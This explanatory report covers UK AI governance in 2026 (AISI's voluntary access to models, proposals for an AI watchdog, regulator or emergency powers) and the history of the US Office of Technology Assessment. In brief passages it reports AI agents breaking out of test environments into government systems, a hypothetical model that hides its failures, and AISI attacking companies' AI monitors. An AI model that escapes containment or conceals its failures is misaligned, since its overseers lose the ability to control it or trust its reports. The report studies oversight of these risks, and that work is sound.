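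Burnham published the letter on 30 November, a day after it was dated, and told the Commons Liaison Committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports him saying that November had brought more AI-assisted cyber attacks than the previous six months combined. He announced the AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. He also proposed the Manchester Compact, an international agreement for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it.

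At home the checks remained voluntary. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

### Access by permission

The most common complaint about AISI is that it depends on the companies' goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. A company can give AISI a week with a model instead of a month, withhold its internal results, or stop cooperating. Companies have the strongest incentive to do this when the danger is greatest, because a company with an alarming model and a rival close behind has the most to lose from a bad report.

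In his October speech, Narayan praised the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors, and explained that Parliament's earlier laws on child labour had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison with AISI is awkward because AISI has a hundred experts but no law to enforce.

Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can point to the cooperation AISI has obtained under it. Companies have given AISI models before release, let its staff attack the monitors they use on their own AI systems, and discussed how they develop their models. An inspector with a warrant might get little beyond the documents the law listed, because lawyers would then decide what to hand over. Companies also benefit, because AISI finds faults that their own staff have missed.

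British law would also have limited reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. But de Zoete and Burnikell were worried about models that companies use internally, and Anthropic and OpenAI do most of their internal work with models in the United States. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be easier to cover. Unless other countries passed similar laws, a UK law would therefore do more to ensure testing before release than to address the internal use described in the letter.

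If the companies stopped cooperating, AISI could still buy access to released models like any other customer and download open-weight ones, which are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. But it would lose early warning and knowledge of what happens inside the laboratories. Those two advantages make it more useful to ministers than a good university department.

The voluntary system has worked better than one might have expected in 2023, but it has mostly been tested in cases where companies had little reason to refuse. Ministers did not originally present it as permanent. In February 2024 the government made a case for binding requirements on the few developers of the most capable models, and said that every country would eventually need legislation once it understood the risks better. AISI has since provided a good deal of that understanding. Later proposals would give AISI, or a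 separate regulator, a statutory basis.

### A risk assessor beside a growth taskforce

The AI Taskforce aims for public services to adopt AI quickly, and AISI may find reasons for them not to. Both are in the Cabinet Office, and Narayan leads the Taskforce while speaking for the government on AI safety. They also share some staff, as Leung became AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser at the same time (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

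The Taskforce might, for example, want to put a new AI model into every benefits office by the spring when AISI's tests show that it sometimes hides its failures. A bank using the three lines model would refer such a disagreement to a board, and auditors would check the outcome. In the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Narayan could settle it in a private meeting. He might well decide to wait, but nobody outside would learn of the disagreement, and AISI's staff would know that their minister had promised growth.

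One reply is that the old arrangement was no freer from conflicts of interest. DSIT promoted the AI industry too, and the policy analyst Gavin Freeguard, whom Ball quotes, thought it had been captured by American technology companies and AI hype. Leung also had two roles before the move, as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Kyle argued in 2025 that the country could not take the opportunities of AI without reducing its risks. If he was right, it makes some sense to keep the work on opportunities and the work on risks close together, because an assessor who sits near the people buying AI systems can warn them before they sign a contract.

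The November letter also counts against the idea that the Taskforce has silenced AISI. It told the prime minister that nobody knows how to make a model behave consistently as its developers intend, which is inconvenient for a government trying to spread AI through the civil service. But the letter became public because Burnham wanted it published, and it supported the international agreement he was announcing. Its warnings were about companies and the world, and little in them would embarrass a British minister.

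A harder test would be whether AISI could publish a finding that a system the government had already bought was unsafe. It has no protected right to do so. This could be fixed without moving AISI again. For example, a standing rule could require it to publish its main findings after a fixed delay, with cuts only for security, and a parliamentary committee could be given access to the rest.

### Close to one prime minister

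The argument for putting AISI at the centre of government rests on speed and authority. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter was dated a Sunday, and by Monday afternoon there was a Cabinet committee. The outside panels that review resilience plans have no such direct route to the prime minister. According to Ball, the Government Digital Service, a small technical team that put public services online after 2011, succeeded early on because the Cabinet Office forced reluctant departments to cooperate.

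A body that depends on one prime minister's interest can lose its position when that prime minister leaves or becomes busy with something else. By 2026 the Digital Service was in the culture department, which has much less power in Whitehall. DSIT had existed for little more than three years when Burnham abolished it. The AI Cabinet Committee has no more protection than the committee on threats that an earlier government disbanded before Covid-19.

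Reorganisation disrupts even units that come out of it stronger. A consultant who works with the government told Ball in July that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. AISI listed at least six pieces of work in the first 23 days of that July, but only two between then and 28 September. Summer holidays and the security incident may explain much of the drop. The institute's leadership also changed in those months. It had an interim director before the move and de Zoete by November, and Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September.

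AISI has nevertheless survived better than most of its parent department's work. Rishi Sunak's government founded it, Keir Starmer's renamed it and Burnham's moved it. It probably lasted because each prime minister found it useful, and because replacing a hundred specialists would take years. This political protection is real, but it would be weakest if AISI's findings became unwelcome, or if a government wanted the money for something else during a quiet year for AI.

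An Act of Parliament would protect AISI's existence but not its influence, because a statutory institute far from the centre of government could publish excellent reports that no prime minister read. Parliament could in principle provide for both by giving AISI a legal remit and a right to publish while leaving its director free to brief the prime minister. So far, ministers have moved AISI closer to the prime minister without giving it a statutory basis.

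### Is a body for one technology enough?

AISI meets a large part of the case for a dedicated UK body. Neither Ord's small AI unit nor the Lords' Office could have tested GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulated cyber attack. Deep knowledge of one technology takes specialist staff, expensive computing and long relationships with a few companies, and a general risk office would be unlikely to match that knowledge. If a government set up such an office now, building another AI laboratory inside it would be wasteful.

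Specialisation limits what AISI can cover, though. It studies biology only where AI is involved, such as whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon or whether coding agents can rebuild a biological design tool from a published paper. A pathogen that skilled people engineered without AI would be outside its remit, as would a danger from a technology that few people have heard of yet. The government could create another institute for each new technology, and AISI's early growth suggests that this can be quick. But ministers created AISI only after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI. Somebody has to notice the next dangerous technology earlier than that, and an AI institute has no particular reason to look for it.

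AISI also can't tell ministers how much AI matters compared with other risks. It can report that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete is doubling every few months, but not whether the next £50 million would do more good if spent on testing models, stockpiling vaccines or strengthening the grid. Officials should be able to make that comparison using the national risk assessment, but it has no entry that would let them do so for AI. The cross-sector team's register might have supplied one.

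Preparedness is a separate gap. When AISI warns that models can carry out longer attacks, someone still has to find out whether hospitals could cope with one. AISI's staff have neither the remit nor the background to inspect a hospital's emergency plan. A general auditor could do that without knowing much about AI, if it could start from AISI's findings. It could also check whether AISI's own experiments are safe and whether ministers acted on AISI's advice.

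A general body would therefore have a smaller job than the one Ord or the Lords described in 2021. It would watch for technologies that have no institute yet, compare risks across fields, and check whether departments have prepared for the risks specialists warn them about. This would take a few dozen generalists and auditors, who would depend on AISI for nearly everything they said about AI.

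## Proposals for an independent AI watchdog or regulator

In June 2025 the think tank Policy Exchange proposed an Office for Superintelligence, an independent body to check how well the government was preparing for AI. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Other proposals since 2023 would go further, giving ministers or a public body powers over the companies that build or use AI. By early December 2026 ministers had adopted none of these proposals, and Andy Burnham wanted an international agreement before any AI bill.

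### The Office for Superintelligence

*Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (2025), by the former Downing Street adviser Ed de Minckwitz, argued that Britain's political, bureaucratic and regulatory structures did not suit the speed and scale of technological change. A year later, de Minckwitz warned peers against letting departments assess their own work.

According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, the Office would give public bodies expert guidance and audit how prepared the government is for the technology. It would work alongside a "superintelligence council" of AI ministers, one from each department, which would write rolling five-year and ten-year plans. Senior officials would have to take AI training.

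For example, the health department's AI minister might tell the council how hospitals would keep working if an AI-assisted attack shut down their record systems. The Office would then check whether the hospitals had paper forms, spare equipment and staff who had practised using them.

A cyberattack in November 2026 on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, showed why such checks might be useful. The Prime Minister's Office said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause, a review of the lessons for government, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then advised people to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks. A standing auditor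 could have reviewed the defences beforehand, though it would have had no power to repair them.

The Office's two duties conflict because it would be auditing the results of its own advice. De Minckwitz also took a broad view of preparedness because he feared that Britain would fall behind economically as well as geopolitically. An auditor with that remit might criticise one department for using AI carelessly and another for using too little of it. Both are reasonable things to check, but the auditor would need to grade them separately.

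Narayan was a backbench Labour MP when he endorsed the report. The AI Cabinet Committee that Burnham announced in November 2026 partly resembles the council, because it brings ministers together on AI. Ministers have not announced an equivalent of the Office, which would check their work.

### How the Office for Budget Responsibility works

Policy Exchange modelled its proposal on the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal forecaster. Before 2010 the Treasury produced the official forecasts for the economy and public borrowing, and chancellors had reason to prefer optimistic ones. George Osborne set up the OBR in May 2010, and Parliament gave it a legal basis in the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011.

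The Act requires the OBR to report on whether the public finances are sustainable and to produce at least two forecasts a year. The chancellor appoints its chair, but the Commons Treasury Committee can veto either the appointment or dismissal of the chair.

Before a Budget, the OBR sends the chancellor draft forecasts in confidence. The Treasury replies with its planned tax and spending measures, and the OBR examines the estimated cost of each one and works out the effect on borrowing. It then judges whether the government has a better than even chance of meeting its own fiscal rules, and publishes everything on Budget day. By law, it can see any government information it reasonably needs, and officials must explain that information if asked.

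The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has no power over policy, and the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 forbids it to consider what alternative policies would do. It can therefore report that the chancellor will probably miss a target, but it cannot stop a tax cut or say that a different tax would work better. The restriction on considering alternatives helps keep it out of party politics. Under the same rule, an AI office could report that hospitals were unprepared for an AI-assisted attack, but could not recommend a law on AI companies.

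The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) gets its influence partly from the investors who lend to the government. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The price of government bonds fell sharply, and ministers reversed most of the cuts within weeks. Investors had other reasons to worry, but the missing forecast made things worse. Parliament has since given the OBR the power to publish its own assessment if a chancellor announces very large measures without asking for one.

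### Do independent fiscal bodies improve anything?

The evidence is stronger for forecasts than for decisions. Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. Governments overestimated their budget balance by an average of 0.2% of national income one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Chile avoided this bias, and Frankel gave much of the credit to the independent experts who supply the main assumptions behind its budgets.

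*Independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found that countries with a fiscal watchdog had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, and kept to their fiscal rules more often. This is a correlation, and governments that already take their finances seriously may be more willing to create a watchdog.

The OBR has made serious mistakes. For years it expected productivity growth to recover much more than it did, and in November 2025 it cut its medium-term forecast from 1.3% a year to 1.0%. Its independence kept the chancellor's hopes from influencing the forecast, but did not prevent this error, because many economists shared the assumption that growth would recover.

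The effect of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) on decisions is harder to see. Chancellors have rewritten their fiscal rules several times since 2010, often when they were about to miss them, and public debt is well above its 2010 level. Much of that debt came from the pandemic and the energy crisis, which no forecaster could have prevented. The OBR has probably made it harder for chancellors to hide bad news, which is useful, but they can still ignore it.

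### The Climate Change Committee

Peers who want a resilience watchdog usually cite the Climate Change Committee rather than the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The Climate Change Act 2008 created the committee and set a legal target for emissions, which is now net zero by 2050. The committee recommends a limit for each five-year period, called a carbon budget, and Parliament votes on it. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and ministers must reply. Unlike the OBR, it can recommend policies.

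The UK met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022. It's hard to say how much credit the committee deserves, because the recession after 2008 also cut emissions. The legal targets have also given outsiders a way to challenge ministers. In 2022 and 2024, campaigners persuaded the High Court that the government's climate plans did not meet the Act's requirements.

In a July 2026 speech carried by Westminster Brief, Lord Harris described a watchdog for resilience. An Act would require departments, councils and large businesses to prepare for emergencies, and an arm's-length body would monitor their progress. Both Houses would set up committees to examine the body's annual reports. The duties would cover any kind of emergency, which could include one caused by AI.

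The committee's work on adaptation is a closer precedent than its work on emissions. Under the same Act, it checks whether the country is ready for floods, heat and other effects of climate change, where no single number measures success. In 2023 it examined 45 outcomes the country needed to achieve. It found fully credible plans for only five, and sufficient progress in reducing the risk for none. The committee could judge preparedness without a numerical target, but its criticism had not led to enough action. An auditor of AI preparedness might well have the same difficulty.

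Parliament can also remove legal protection. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if they returned to power. Repeal would need a majority in Parliament, so the committee is still safer than a unit in the Cabinet Office.

### Can anyone mark an AI forecast?

| | Budget watchdog | Climate watchdog | AI watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Borrowing and debt | Emissions and adaptation | Danger from AI, and preparedness for it |
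| How others can check it | Compare forecasts with results each year | Compare emissions with legal limits | No agreed measure yet |
| Where the key information is | Mostly in government | Mostly in public statistics | Largely in private companies |
| Who else puts pressure on ministers | Lenders | Courts and campaigners | Nobody with comparable influence |

Anyone can compare the OBR's borrowing forecast with the result a year later, and the OBR publishes its own review of its errors. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) main warning to Burnham in November 2026, that AI could outpace human control, cannot be checked this way. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes the prime minister reading it to MPs. The passage gives no probability or date, so it would be hard to prove wrong later. That is reasonable in a warning, but an office could not build a record of accuracy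 on such judgements.

Adding a probability would not help much when the event is rare. Suppose an optimist puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a pessimist puts it at 1%. The optimist would give ten years without a catastrophe a 99% chance and the pessimist would give it 90%, so a decade without one would only slightly favour the optimist's estimate. If neither changed their estimate, it would take about 250 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the optimist's by ten to one.

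An AI office could instead build a track record by forecasting nearer events, such as the length of hacking task the best model will complete next year, how far open-weight models will lag behind, or how many violations an AI monitor will miss. AISI already measures all three. Officials could score the forecasts every year and would quickly learn if the office was consistently too relaxed or too alarmed. But the office could predict hacking ability very well and still misjudge how much damage hackers would do with it.

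Setting targets is a separate problem because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of definitions of acceptable harm as the first of ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The committee wants the government to decide what harm is acceptable and answer to Parliament for those decisions. Ministers could start with targets for preparedness, which are easier to define than targets for risk. For example, they could require every hospital to be able to run for three days without its computer network, which an auditor could test.

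The OBR's right to information would also be much less useful to an AI office, because it covers only information the government holds. An AI office with the same right could read departments' emergency plans and AISI's test results, but not the results of a company's own tests on an unreleased model. To see those, it would need Parliament to create a right of access to information held by companies, which the OBR has never needed.

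In November 2025 readers found the Budget forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) online before the chancellor had given her speech, and the OBR's chair resigned. An AI office might hold more dangerous material, such as details of how a model helped someone design a pathogen, so it would need far better security.

The model therefore suits only part of the Office for Superintelligence's job. Auditors can check government preparedness much as the Climate Change Committee checks adaptation. To forecast AI danger independently, forecasters would need much better access to companies, and their predictions of nearer-term events would need to be scored publicly. Even then, their estimates for catastrophes would rest mainly on judgement.

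### Four proposals with powers over companies

A preparedness auditor would not constrain AI companies. Four other proposals would impose duties on them or create powers over them.

| Proposal | Main power | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI regulator | Hold developers to broad safety principles | When a company develops one of the most advanced models |
| AI Authority | Coordinate regulators and accredit outside auditors | When a business develops, deploys or uses AI |
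| Statutory AISI, with duties on developers | AISI tests and advises, while others enforce the duties | When a well-funded company develops a highly capable model |
| Emergency powers | Demand information, direct a company, restrict access to a model | During an acute AI incident |

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposes that the UK add a frontier regulator to oversee the development of the most advanced AI models. Since 2022 the UK has mostly governed AI where people use it, through existing regulators such as the medicines regulator, which covers AI in medical devices.

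The proposed regulator would be "principles-based", meaning that the law would set a broad aim, such as preventing serious misuse of a model, and each company would have to show how it meets that aim. A rule-based regulator would instead order companies to run particular tests. Principles last longer when the technology is changing, because a test that works this year may be useless next year.

The main objection is that nobody knows how a company could meet a demanding principle. The Straits Times reports that AISI found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, so requiring the best existing method would not be enough. Vague principles also favour companies with many lawyers. One reply is that uncertainty is a reason to make the developer prove its case. A regulator could reject a claim that the developer could not support, even if the regulator didn't know how to make the model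 safe.

The regulator would also have limited reach. Ritchie and colleagues concede that the UK has neither America's direct influence over the industry nor the EU's power over markets. They hope that good British rules could set an example for other democracies, but that example would not protect anyone until other countries followed it.

Ministers could give the job of regulating frontier AI to an existing regulator instead of creating a new one. Ritchie and colleagues describe how the government did this for online harms, first planning a new regulator and then giving the powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator. But few existing regulators have staff who can test frontier AI models, so most would need AISI's help or years of recruitment.

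### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It passed the Lords but fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and he brought it back in March 2025. The bill would create an AI Authority to find gaps between existing regulators, monitor AI risks across the economy and look ahead for new ones. Its job would be similar to that of the cross-sector risk team ministers announced in 2024, but the Authority would have a basis in law.

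Ministers would set companies' duties in later regulations. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have to appoint an AI officer. Companies that train models would have to give the Authority a record of the data they used and let auditors accredited by the Authority examine their systems.

The objection is that these duties would cover too many businesses. Read literally, the bill would require a bakery that used a chatbot to answer customers to have an AI officer. The bill's defenders can reply that it also contains a principle of proportionality, so ministers could give small firms very light duties. But the bill is weaker on the greatest dangers, because it gives the Authority no explicit power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

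### A statutory institute that does not regulate

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) responded to a bill that the new Labour government was drafting. Press reports suggested that the bill would make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. The think tank broadly supported both aims.

It proposed that Parliament give AISI a legal basis and operational freedom, but no power to regulate. AISI would develop tests, set standards and help outside assessors check companies' safety practices. Large developers would have binding duties to manage and report risks, but AISI would not enforce them. Ministers might hold the enforcement powers at first, and a new regulator might take over later.

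The split was meant to maintain companies' trust, since they may share less with an institute that can punish them. The paper's model was the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health records and is independent of the health department by law. A separate regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, handles enforcement. As a warning, the think tank cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which ministers had planned to make independent but never did. It believed this had reduced the centre's effectiveness.

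Critics could object that AISI would still have to ask companies for access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider AISI highly effective but argue that its way of working, which depends on seeing the best models before release, is under threat. The Tony Blair Institute would reply that binding duties on companies can secure access without making AISI the enforcer, but this works only if another body exists to enforce them. If Parliament passed only the AISI half of the plan, AISI would be better protected from ministers but just as dependent on companies.

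Funding is also uneven. The paper compared £10 million to build up existing regulators' capabilities with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. It suggested asking the industry to help pay for testing, as other regulated sectors do. These payments would need to be compulsory, or a company could threaten to stop paying after a bad result.

The Tony Blair Institute had earlier proposed that AISI's forerunner, the Foundation Model Taskforce, report directly to the prime minister. In 2024 it recommended arm's-length status for AISI instead. Ministers have since moved AISI towards the earlier model, bringing it closer to Burnham.

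Some of the 2024 paper's reasoning is also out of date. It concluded that the security risks from models at the time were too limited to justify restrictive rules. Two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. This report strengthens the case for the plan's binding duties and makes a long wait for a regulator harder to defend.

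### Emergency powers

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that published *Future Proof* in 2021, released a report on what ministers could do once an AI emergency had begun. It argued that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and that the voluntary safeguards were "imperfect and fragile". The law firm Burges Salmon summarises the report in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

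It proposed that, in an emergency, ministers could require information from an AI company, direct what the company did, and restrict access to a model if necessary. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. If criminals used AI agents to attack several hospitals at once, for example, officials would ask the company which accounts were running the agents and order it to block them. If the attackers kept opening new accounts, ministers could order the company to switch off the model's hacking abilities, or the whole model, until hospitals had repaired their systems.

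Ministers could abuse such powers, or act on a mistaken warning and close a service that millions of people rely on. Parliament addressed similar concerns in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations if existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and expire after 30 days even if they do. AI powers could have similar limits.

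Another objection is that the 2004 Act may already give ministers enough power. It covers threats of serious damage to human welfare, so a large attack on hospitals would probably qualify. But no government has used these powers, and officials would have to write rules for AI companies during the crisis. The think tank's proposal would let officials settle the rules in advance and rehearse them with the companies.

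Emergency powers would come too late for some dangers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a foreign company might ignore a UK government order. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience therefore made emergency response one of four aims, alongside anticipating threats, preventing them and regularly testing preparedness. It took this framework from the UK's approach to biological security and wanted ministers to publish a national AI security strategy along the same lines.

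### Where ministers stand in late 2026

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. By December 2026, it had not introduced a bill to create these rules, despite growing pressure from Parliament.

The most drastic proposal was a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers urged Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot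 to propose a law, and such bills rarely pass without the government's help.

A ban would need a workable test for superintelligence that could be applied before anyone finished building it. Its supporters can reply that the law should apply early because acting afterwards may be impossible. A British ban would do little about models built in America or China, which is presumably why the letter also called for an international agreement.

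Narayan went further in rejecting the need for a law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told an audience at the Labour conference that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the data centres and energy to build it, and that copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

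The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the position. A company that trains a model on material without permission may have to pay the owners, but it usually faces a civil lawsuit rather than a criminal charge. The company could also buy licences or train the model abroad. Getty Images dropped part of its case against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright law protects authors and photographers, so a company could comply with it and still build a dangerous model.

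Narayan (2026) sounded more open in a letter of 23 September to the Commons business committee, saying that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) supported legislation. Sobel, who chairs the committee, called for a single AI regulator with the power to enforce its decisions. The government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators in its reply on 20 November.

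Two days before that reply, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its list of ten gaps, which include legal access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on models that companies use internally, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop deployment. The committee recommended a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, along with targeted laws, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It did not think any one of these would be enough.

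When last asked about an AI bill, on 30 November, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes G20 members will agree the Manchester Compact at their summit in November 2027, but accepts that governments might have to start on safeguards before then. He also said independent experts might work inside AI companies. The government has set no timetable for domestic legislation.

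Ministers are relying on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill provides a way to add further requirements, but Burnham acknowledged that it does not fully address AI.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gives a good argument for seeking an agreement first: most of the leading models come from firms based in the US and China, beyond the reach of British law. But if the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, the best models will manage tasks about five times as long by the time of the summit. A bill that followed the summit would take months more to pass.

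The argument applies best to a ban on superintelligence or a rule about training, because companies could escape either by moving abroad. It is weaker for emergency powers, because a British minister could at least order a company to stop serving users in the UK. It hardly applies to the Office for Superintelligence, which would audit British departments and need no other country's agreement.

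## The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The US Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Technology assessment is the expert study of a technology's likely effects and of what a government could do about them. OTA produced about 750 reports, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. It did only assessment, one of the five jobs a risk body can have.

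### Experts who answered to Congress

Congress had very few scientific advisers in the 1960s, while the president had plenty. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees deciding whether to pay for a research programme often took advice from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in executive agencies. Even before OTA existed, opponents argued that it would duplicate existing bodies, and that Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) or its researchers at the Congressional Research Service could do the work more cheaply.

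Under *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, OTA's basic function was to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Executive departments had to give OTA information on request. Its board could subpoena witnesses and documents, so in principle the board could have demanded evidence from a company, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot do. But the Act barred OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities, so it could not have run anything like AISI's cyber tests.

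The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, plus OTA's director, who had no vote. The chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director for six years but could dismiss them sooner. A council made up of ten outside experts and the heads of the two older agencies advised the board.

This design did not work well at first. *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, which supports reviving OTA, describes board members who had their own aides working inside the office. By 1977 the first director had resigned, a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking OTA over, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. The next director, Russell Peterson, wanted to set his own broad agenda. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* records that the board resisted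 and that he lasted barely a year. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, went back to answering committees' requests and kept out of party disputes. The board in turn stopped interfering in hiring and the choice of advisers.

### How a study worked

The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, either on their own behalf or for the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start one, and the director could do so after consulting the board. Other members of Congress could not request studies individually.

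OTA's staff planned the study, hired contractors for specialist parts and set up an advisory panel, which deliberately included experts and interested groups who disagreed. Panel members criticised the drafts but did not have to agree on the conclusions, as OTA alone was responsible for those. After outside specialists had reviewed the draft, the board decided whether to release it, but releasing a report did not mean the board endorsed it. The process could take 18 months or more.

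The finished report set out several policies with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and recommended none of them. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explained that many members of Congress do not want to be told what to do and would rather have a trustworthy account of their options. A board with equal numbers from each party could also release a list of options much more easily than a recommendation. Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Wilson Center that this made the analysis look more objective than it was, because somebody still had to decide which effects and options to consider. He had a point, but making recommendations would have required further judgements as well as these.

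OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 from 1985. Official staff counts rose to around 200 in the early 1990s, probably because they began to include contractors.

### The missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. OTA commissioned a background paper on space-based lasers and other beam weapons from Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, and published it in April 1984.

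The best time to destroy a missile is the few minutes when its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so most would be out of range when an attack began. If one in ten were in range, the US would need ten satellites for each one that could fire. The Soviet Union could also build missiles with faster-burning engines, which would give the lasers less time, or attack the satellites first. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide public expectations or national policy.

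The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Gibbons sent it to three outside reviewers, who commended it and advised him to stand by it, and he refused. In a paper of its own, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme and of disclosing sensitive information, and described the three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence. It noted that experts at the programme's office and at Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed Carter's accuracy. In the same paper, however, Heritage praised OTA's independence and considered its quality control as careful as that of its sister agencies.

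In a longer study in 1988, OTA staff examined the shield's software. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the staff saw a significant chance of catastrophic failure the first time the military needed it. Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted".

The US never built the shield. President George H. W. Bush reduced the aim to stopping a limited strike in 1991, and the Clinton administration closed the original programme in 1993. Carter's main conclusion has held up well, but the shield's cost and the end of the Cold War probably did more to stop it than anything OTA published. Heritage had a stronger case on procedure. It was especially worried about papers that the board had neither requested nor reviewed, and OTA would have been safer if senators from both parties had backed the release of a finding this unwelcome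 to a president.

### Comparing weapons of mass destruction

OTA's 1993 report *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* is closer to current debates about extreme risk. It compared attacks on Washington with different weapons and estimated that an aircraft spreading 100 kilograms of anthrax spores on a clear, calm night could kill between one and three million people. Ten times that weight of the nerve agent sarin would kill 3,000 to 8,000, and a one-megaton hydrogen bomb would kill 570,000 to 1.9 million.

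The anthrax figure depended heavily on the weather, falling to between 130,000 and 460,000 on a sunny day with a light breeze. It also assumed an efficient attack on unprotected people, so it was closer to a worst case than a forecast. Even so, at a time when people often discussed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together, it showed members of Congress that a biological weapon could be as deadly as a nuclear one, while a chemical weapon generally could not. Medical experts on bioterrorism were still citing the estimate in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1999.

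### The votes of 1995

Republicans won control of both chambers in the November 1994 elections, after promising smaller government. The House bill to fund Congress for 1996 contained no money for OTA. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, proposed to keep a smaller version inside the Congressional Research Service for $15 million a year, a cut of about a third.

| Date in 1995 | Chamber | Proposal | For | Against |
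|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | House | Substitute Houghton's plan for a Democrat's plan to keep OTA | 228 | 201 |
| 21 June | House | Adopt Houghton's plan | 213 | 214 |
| 22 June | House | Adopt Houghton's plan, in a repeat vote | 220 | 204 |
| 20 July | Senate | Keep OTA's functions for $15 million | 45 | 54 |

The American Institute of Physics's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reported that the House voted again because Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two Democrats who were trying to vote. The attempt to save OTA failed a week after the Senate vote, when negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close it, and it shut on 29 September.

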